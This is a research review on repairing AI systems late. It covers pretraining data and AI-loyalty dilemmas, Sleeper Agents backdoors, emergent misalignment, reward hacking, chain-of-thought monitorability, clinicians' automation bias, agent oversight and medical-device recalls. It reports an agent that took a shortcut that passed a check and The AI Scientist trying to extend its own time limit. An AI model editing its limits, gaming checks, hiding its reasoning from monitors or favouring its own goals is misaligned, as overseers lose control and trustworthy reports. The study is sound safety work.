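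The researchers then gave each model thousands of invented dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether the successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing the discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. On dilemmas that the synthetic texts did not cover, the good stories lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad stories made no difference.

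All the models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good stories. This is only limited evidence that post-training cannot undo what a model absorbed earlier, because the safety examples used in post-training mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the dilemmas were about deception and the pursuit of power. Better-matched examples might have closed more of the gap.

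The model trained on extra stories of bad AI chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model after pretraining, but after post-training it, too, chose that action less often than the ordinary model did. One possible reason is that post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model has learned to represent clearly.

The most useful result for late repair comes from Tice and colleagues, who varied when a model read stories of well-behaved AI. They took a model that had already trained on 550 billion tokens and trained it on one billion more, half of them from such stories. After post-training, it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had read about ten times as many of these stories throughout pretraining. They trained each version only once, so the two-point difference may not mean much. A developer could give an existing model this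 extra training without repeating pretraining, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time for each model.

The good stories lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points. Choosing between two printed options is also very different from acting well with access to a company's files, but the models were too weak for more realistic tests.

### Borrowing early safety from another model

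A developer whose model lacks early safety training may be able to transfer some of its benefit from a model that had it. The developer would use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a "teacher". *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. The teacher was safe but not very capable. The students were ordinary models, and the first was the same size as the teacher.

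After distillation and safety post-training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics to see how much of their safety would last. The table shows average compliance with harmful requests before and after this fine-tuning, and average accuracy on general tests.

| Model | Harmful requests met, before mathematics | Harmful requests met, after mathematics | Accuracy on general tests |
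|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with safety in pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student with safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student that imitated the teacher's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student whose own answers the teacher corrected | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

A buyer who tested these models before the mathematics training would have seen little difference between them. Afterwards, the student that copied the teacher's answers complied with almost a sixth of the harmful requests. The student that wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's corrections did much better, probably because the corrections addressed mistakes it was inclined to make. It closed about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary post-training and the teacher, and stayed as capable as before.

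Less of the benefit carried over to bigger models from another family. For a student with 8 billion parameters, compliance with harmful requests after the mathematics training was 11.9% with the teacher's help and 16.7% without, which closes about 30% of the gap. Harmful fine-tuning was even harder to withstand. Once a fifth or more of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the 1.7-billion-parameter student was no safer than one with ordinary post-training. The teacher complied with only 23.2% of harmful requests when a fifth of the examples were harmful, but with 40.8% when two-fifths were. Safety learned early lasted longer than safety added late, but it also weakened as the share of harmful examples grew.

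So a late step can give a model part of the benefit of early safety work, if somebody has already done that work on another model. Shang and colleagues had only one such model to use as a teacher, and they also needed the prompts from its safety pretraining.

### When the old behaviour comes back

A model that turns harmful after fine-tuning on harmful examples may have learned the behaviour from those examples, so these results do not establish that post-training only covers up what a model learned earlier. The return of a behaviour after harmless training is better evidence that it was there all along.

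Shang and colleagues tested machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. They applied a standard unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter model with considerable knowledge of hazardous biology, and its score on a biology test fell to 28.1%. They then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics, and the score rose to 36.3%. Mathematics exercises don't teach biology, so the model must have kept some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

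Another model, whose developers had left the hazardous material out of pretraining, rose only from 24.6% to 25.2% after the same mathematics training. When Shang and colleagues used it to teach the knowledgeable model, the student rose from 31.3% to 32.0% after that training. The student had started slightly higher than the unlearned model but barely changed, so a developer who looked only at the first score would have picked the less durable method. The student did worse on general tests, however, averaging 51.4% compared with 56.9% for the unlearned model.

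*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the usual starting point for research on behaviour that survives later training. According to Li and colleagues' summary, researchers planted hidden behaviours in models, and these persisted through several kinds of safety training. One was adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. Because the researchers planted the behaviours, the experiment did not show that such faults would arise by accident.

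Later work found that a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also start behaving badly in unrelated ways, without anyone directly training it to. This is called emergent misalignment. For example, models that learned to write code with security holes also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

Reward hacking, in which a model games its training score, can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025 using the company's own reward-based training methods. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that later training on human feedback left the Anthropic model misaligned in some contexts. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the behaviour in question is allowed, worked better. The idea is that a model that takes a shortcut with permission is less likely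 to become dishonest in general. The method substantially reduced the wider misalignment, and Anthropic has used it in training its commercial models.

Dubiński and colleagues examined inoculation prompting and two other common fixes, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All three made the models look well behaved on standard questions. When the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad training examples in some way, the misbehaviour often returned.

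One fix researchers tried was to dilute the bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was one-fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers like code, the rate was 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%. The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be innocent. In another experiment, models were trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. One of these models answered normally when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

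The fix that most resembles a late repair worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only insecure code, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. Even when they asked for answers laid out like code, only 0.41% were misaligned. They stress that this is about ten times the rate on standard questions and that the original model scored zero, so the behaviour had not gone completely. But 0.41% is a small fraction of the 25% they found in a model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code, so the repair removed most of the misalignment even in the context that brought it out. One bad answer in about 250 may be tolerable in a recipe app but not in a program that controls a power station.

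Inoculation prompting gave less consistent results. In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples whose answers matched details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when questions had the same format as the training examples. Training it with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character almost eliminated this in most runs. But when the researchers gave the instruction again after training, the model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Some versions did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the wording was similar. A different inoculation prompt worked much better.

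Inoculation also worked better for GPT-4.1 when it learned from answers it had written itself, which is closer to how companies train models by reward. Given the original training instruction, it then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Similar but harmless instructions no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers did not reliably help a second model. All these experiments used small and rather artificial sets of examples, so the rates are weak evidence of how often commercial models misbehave.

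They do suggest where to look for faults that remain after a repair. Testers should try situations that resemble the suspect training data, which requires knowing what was in it. Developers usually know this, but outside auditors and hospitals that have bought the product usually don't. Outsiders therefore have a practical reason to ask for training records when a company says it has fixed a model.

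If one repair doesn't remove a fault, another may. A developer can train the model again with more or better examples, or go back to a version from before the bad data and retrain without that data. It can do either after release, though people who have downloaded the old model will still have it. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that repeated training may fail too, but going back to an earlier version avoids that problem if the developer knows when the fault began. If it began during pretraining, the developer may have to start almost from scratch, which is possible but very expensive.

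### Monitoring depends on how the model reasons

A developer that can't remove a behaviour can try to catch it as it happens. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can read this reasoning for signs that the model is about to cheat or do damage. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that this works better than watching the model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

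This late check works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning, and a better monitor won't help much if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A company that makes its models more capable in pretraining may therefore weaken a safeguard it plans to rely on after release.

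OpenAI has already seen this in a product. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the company acknowledging that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. The reasoning was often shorter and left out evidence that a monitor needed, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than before.

The cause of the decline is not entirely clear. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that OpenAI's researchers had studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the decline to design, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. But according to The Stack, OpenAI was confident that changes to Astra's architecture were not responsible. Both reports could be true, since architecture might have mattered for other models in the series. If training methods and efforts to save computing power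 are part of the cause, a developer has more room to reverse the decline than if pretraining alone determines it.

Less readable reasoning doesn't mean a model behaves worse. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes it as much more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and less likely to take destructive actions in workplace tests, than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Inc. Russia adds that in some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But as written reasoning becomes less informative, both OpenAI and outsiders have less evidence to confirm such improvements. OpenAI accepts that it needs ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

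Later training can partly restore a monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a form of post-training that encourages a model to include in its reasoning the information that determines its answer. The researchers did not tell the model which kinds of misbehaviour a monitor would look for, and did not reward it for satisfying any particular monitor, since it might then have learned to fool that one. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because of pressure to keep it short or to please a monitor. It also improved monitorability on three sets of tests with models that had not been degraded.

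This remedy acts late, to fix a weakness in a check that also acts late. But the degraded models had lost their openness mostly through later training or compression, and a model that can reason more without writing it out because of better pretraining may be harder to change. The results with ordinary models are encouraging on this point, though a test on a model like Astra would be more convincing.

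A company can also pay for easier monitoring. Inc. Russia described earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power for each answer, an expense that adds up over millions of requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now measures monitorability during training and again before deployment. If the result is poor, the company can still retrain the model, pay for longer reasoning or limit what the model can access, all of which cost less before customers have built their work around the product.

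## Can people who already rely on a system still catch its errors?

People who rely on a system still catch some of its errors, but they can miss ones they would have found on their own. Hospitals and companies can catch more errors by changing what reviewers see and when. But some errors leave no sign in the material reviewers get.

### Why people check less

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at supervising machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated operator can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Operators who seldom run the process by hand also get out of practice, and then have to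 take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. More reliable machines give them even less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that people check automated systems less when other tasks compete for their attention, as happens in most jobs. Both experts and beginners were susceptible, and practice and instructions did not solve the problem. Automation bias led some people to follow wrong advice and others to overlook problems that the system had not flagged.

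Rare errors also make checking feel pointless. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 500 cases and each check takes two minutes. A reviewer who checks everything will spend almost 17 hours for each mistake found. A manager may decide to use that time elsewhere, and a tired reviewer may skip checks without telling anyone. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, therefore warns that reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. People also defer to a system more as its answers become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

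### What happens when the advice is wrong

The clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can give doctors faulty advice without endangering patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

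| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong. Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so the table can't show how much the wrong advice reduced their accuracy. The advice was also wrong far more often than it would be in clinics, and no patient depended on the result. It's hard to say which way these differences bias the figures. Frequent errors should make radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a real product that is nearly always right.

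In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and only 39% with the AI. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary screening.

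The readers might still find more cancers overall with the software than without it. Suppose that prompts help them find an extra 8 of every 100 cancers that the software flags, and that they lose 32 of every 100 that it misses, as in the eye-tracking study. If the software misses a share m of all cancers, then for every 100 cancers:

net gain = 8 × (1 − m) − 32 × m

Readers find more cancers with the software than without it as long as it misses fewer than a fifth of them. The figure of 8 is invented, but the arithmetic shows how reviewers can become worse at catching a system's errors while patients benefit overall. That may well be happening in Swedish breast screening. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, also described in the review, doctors using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure. Cancers found between screening rounds were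 no more common in the AI group. A patient whose cancer the software misses is still worse off if the doctor has stopped looking carefully.

With language models, doctors have to judge a written argument instead of a mark on an image. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of this. In the trial, 44 physicians received six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which they could consult or ignore. For half of the physicians, the suggestions in three cases contained serious errors. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, although all participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Training did not prevent the problem, but the trial can't show whether training reduced it because there was no untrained group for comparison.

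Agreement with a wrong suggestion doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the mistake. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors. The AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them only in some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time, because the case had misled them as well. So most of the apparent deference was a mistake that doctors make unaided, and the remaining difference could be due to chance in a study of this size. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the study's authors was affiliated with the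 company behind the assistant.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Doctors can also ignore good advice. In another trial the review covers, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. A measure that simply makes reviewers more sceptical may therefore cause as many errors as it prevents.

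There is less evidence from ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but comparing notes would not reveal whether a doctor had overlooked a chatbot's mistake without copying its text.

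### Do people lose the skill to check?

Lost skill is harder to restore than lost attention. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

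The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with the software. A hospital that compared only days with and without it would have credited the AI with a gain of about three percentage points, although detection was no better than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in the same way, if doctors in the comparison groups already relied on it.

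The study has serious limits because it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall in detection rates. The two centres that started with the highest rates also saw the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results had been unusually good by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

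A later Norwegian study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish researchers had counted adenomas of any size, so the rates in the table can be compared only within a row.

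| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while still using it on other days | After AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not measured | 36.3% |

The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp ranging from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall for adenomas. The Norwegian study therefore makes a lasting decline of that size unlikely among its own doctors, but a smaller one remains possible. The results for less experienced doctors are weaker because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

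Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have relaxed their attention in a way that wears off once the software is gone. If so, they had not lost their skill. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the software, which didn't help them find more polyps. A trial that switched doctors between the two conditions at random could settle this. The difference matters to a hospital that plans to fall back on its doctors if its software fails. Doctors whose attention has lapsed might need only a few days to readjust, but the software would be down during those days.

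### Can trust be corrected once it has formed?

First impressions of a system can last, but people who know the subject can revise them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani, King and Ragan had participants review the output of an image classifier that was equally accurate for everyone but made its mistakes early for some people and late for others. Experts who saw the mistakes early trusted the classifier less from then on. Experts who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on it too much because they couldn't recognise its mistakes. Order may matter less among physicians. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis*, a review, describes a study in which seeing correct or incorrect suggestions first made no difference to physicians' later decisions.

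People may not become cautious even after they have just seen a system fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged an emergency in a building where a robot offered to show people the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. People in an emergency have little time to think, so office workers may be more careful.

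A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a reviewer find one, and a warning about a particular answer is more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the warnings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

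The traffic light summarised the judgement of three language models from different families. The test may have been too easy, because the researchers had planted the errors and the other models had no particular reason to share them. But Kim and colleagues found that models often share real errors. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green and the physician would be more confident than before. A trial with errors that the models made themselves would be a better guide to practice.

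Another common proposal is to have the system explain its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone.

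This doesn't show that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a bare diagnosis. Those who saw the ranked list chose its wrong first entry 80% of the time, even though a list of alternatives is supposed to discourage doctors from settling on one answer too soon. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), so better advice could explain some of the improvement. The comparison of errors is rough because the model got different cases wrong in each format. Still, the results fit an earlier warning about explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that a convincing explanation can lead people to follow flawed advice,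 as when a doctor relies on it because the explanation doesn't conflict with the doctor's beliefs.

A reviewer can also decide before seeing the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose ingredients to replace in a meal. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received advice with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to avoid those designs.

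Deciding first should also keep reviewers in practice, because they continue to do the task themselves. But they then do all the work the system was meant to save. An organisation could limit this extra work by withholding the system's answer in only a random tenth of cases, which would also let it track how well its staff perform alone.

The timing of a correction also matters, and earlier is not always better. Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), had 319 people follow a robot through a virtual building. After the robot made a mistake, it apologised, promised to do better or gave a reason to trust it. None of these worked immediately after the mistake, but all of them could restore trust when the robot waited until it next asked the person to follow it. A company could therefore use a well-timed apology to persuade people to rely on a product that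 still has the same fault.

The best evidence that later corrections can work better than earlier ones comes from research on news. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed people headlines and told them which were true and which were false before, during or after reading. When participants judged the headlines again a week later, labels shown after a headline had reduced mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown alongside it and 5.7% for labels shown before it. This may be because people remember a correction better once they have formed a view.

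This result transfers only partly to AI. It suggests that reviewers would learn more from being told the right answer just after judging a case than from a warning at the start of the day. But the researchers already knew which headlines were false, whereas an organisation often doesn't know which of a system's answers are wrong. The participants also had no decision to make during the week, while a doctor may treat a patient within the hour. And the corrections came seconds after participants read a headline, whereas governance may act years after a hospital has bought a product. The experiment shows how to teach people to recognise errors, but it doesn't support releasing a faulty system and correcting it later.

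### Overseeing systems that act

Checking becomes harder when an AI agent carries out a whole task instead of giving one piece of advice. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether agents can do routine analysis. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those figures. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

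Another error was even harder to spot. The laboratory's analysis can pass data between two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. If an agent overlooks this difference, each label in an analysis of a fly's steps is off by one video frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks normal.

Passi and Singh conclude that to oversee an agent, people must know what it can do and how it tends to fail, see enough of what it is doing, be able to limit its actions, and be able to step in before a mistake becomes serious. Companies usually concentrate on the last of these by providing pause buttons and requests for approval, but a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong.

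Giving people more information doesn't necessarily help them notice errors. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. The laboratory's lead researcher checked the analysis of steps more quickly by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but it requires someone who knows how flies walk, and it would not reveal labels that were off by one frame.

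This fieldwork shows how errors escape notice but doesn't measure how often they do. It mainly concerns one laboratory, where researchers were looking for mistakes and had time to find them. An office worker with a deadline would probably find fewer.

An alert reviewer who sees only the final output has no chance of catching an error like the one with the single fly, because the output was correct. Some other errors are out of reach even for a reviewer who can inspect every step:

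- Errors that appear only across many cases. Doctors could not see the sepsis program's overall failure rate from one patient's alert, and their discretion did little to correct the program that predicted cost instead of need.
- Cases that never reach the reviewer. If a hiring program rejects a good applicant and the recruiter reads only the shortlist, the recruiter has nothing to correct.
- Mistakes that the reviewer would also make. The family doctors in the simulated consultations often reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

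For these errors, an organisation needs different information, such as a sample of the rejected applications.

### Moving oversight to before the system acts

If people are poor at watching a system work, they could put more effort into instructing it beforehand, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every action, the agent saves her little time, but if she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she may discover a problem after it has done damage.

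Baum and colleagues propose that she give the agent a "normative agenda" before it starts. This is a set of rules, limits and values, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. She might forbid it to mention unpublished results to journalists and require it to pass on any complaint from a student. After the agent has worked for a while, she inspects what it did and why, and revises the agenda. She still has to intervene when the agent asks for help, but she no longer has to watch it constantly.

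The proposal builds on Thomas Sheridan's earlier work on automation, which divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up for long, so Baum and colleagues shift effort to the stages before and after it. They also explain that instructing a software agent takes more work than instructing a person, because a human assistant gradually learns what a research group cares about and can ask when something is unclear. The head of the group can't count on an agent to do the same, so she has to put her broader aims into a form that it can follow and she can later check.

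She can't foresee everything, though. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued about how much to tell their agents. With brief instructions, an agent had to invent much of the method and could get it wrong. Detailed instructions took the scientists more work and risked giving away the solution the agent was meant to find. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

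An agent may also break its rules. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When some experiments exceeded the time limit its testers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Besides a written rule, the testers needed a limit that the system could not change. Inspection afterwards is also weak because it depends on human attention, which fades when nothing seems to go wrong.

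Baum and colleagues recognise that the process can fail when people write the agenda, when someone translates it into a form the agent can use, when the agent ignores it, or when people inspect the results. They argue that the person in charge must answer for what the agent does even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Passi and Singh worry more about users who take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. These views conflict only if the user lacks real control. The head of a research group can reasonably answer for the rules she wrote, but not for a flaw in the model's training that its developer never told her about.

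The paper is philosophical and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many errors an agenda would prevent. An agenda's practical appeal is that a user can write one at any time. An organisation that has relied on an agent for years can still set new limits before the agent's next task. Those limits would be early for that task, even though they come late in the product's life. But new instructions protect only the organisation that writes them, so a fault in the product would remain for every other customer.

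## Can a faulty product be found and withdrawn once it is in wide use?

Companies can find and withdraw a faulty AI product after millions of people have started using it, and OpenAI once did so in less than a week. But it can take years if the fault shows up only across many cases or if customers have come to depend on the product.

To correct a product already in wide use, somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to its cause, change or withdraw the product, and deal with whatever remains. A hospital might know that a program works badly but not why, or know why but have nothing to replace it with. The best records of these steps come from regulators, who publish recalls of medical devices that use AI, and from OpenAI, which has published detailed accounts of GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT.

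### Noticing the fault

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and keeps a public database of recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched it for the 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), they reported 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall doesn't always take a device out of use, because the manufacturer may be able to repair it or update its software on site.

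Manufacturers began 43.4% of recalls of AI medical devices within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices take this route, which doesn't require manufacturers to run a study on patients first. A fault that leads to a recall within months was probably there at release, so many of these recalls addressed failures that began before the device was in use.

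The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of faults. If a manufacturer recalls software that runs on five devices, Lee and colleagues count five recalls, so a few faulty products could account for much of the early peak. Only 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how long after approval devices were recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, typically 458 days after approval, and a quarter of those recalls took about three years or longer. The newest devices had hardly had time for a recall, so the typical delay will probably grow as they age. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers, but Ren, Zheng and colleagues found that a similar share of devices,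 4.8%, had been recalled.

Clinical testing before release might have prevented some of these recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in the raw figures, but it shrank when they adjusted for more differences between devices. The last column of the table gives their estimates for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no safety reports against it.

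| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of a recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

The estimates in the last column are so uncertain that there may be no real difference between them. But Ren and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards zero, so they may have understated the benefit of testing. Hardware also complicates the comparison. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware.

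### Faults that never reach the record

A device that has never been recalled may be safe, or it may have a fault that nobody has noticed. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in their study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But these companies may also have more customers and better systems for handling complaints, and so find more of their faults. Recall data can't separate the two explanations.

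The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 such reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a blood-glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, accounted for 63% of them. The paper also attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own breakdown the four largest product categories account for about 82%. The products with the most reports may be unusually faulty or very widely used, or their makers may be diligent about reporting. Nobody can tell which from the database, because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

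The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 32% included no date. Neither of the reported deaths turned out to have a known connection with the device.

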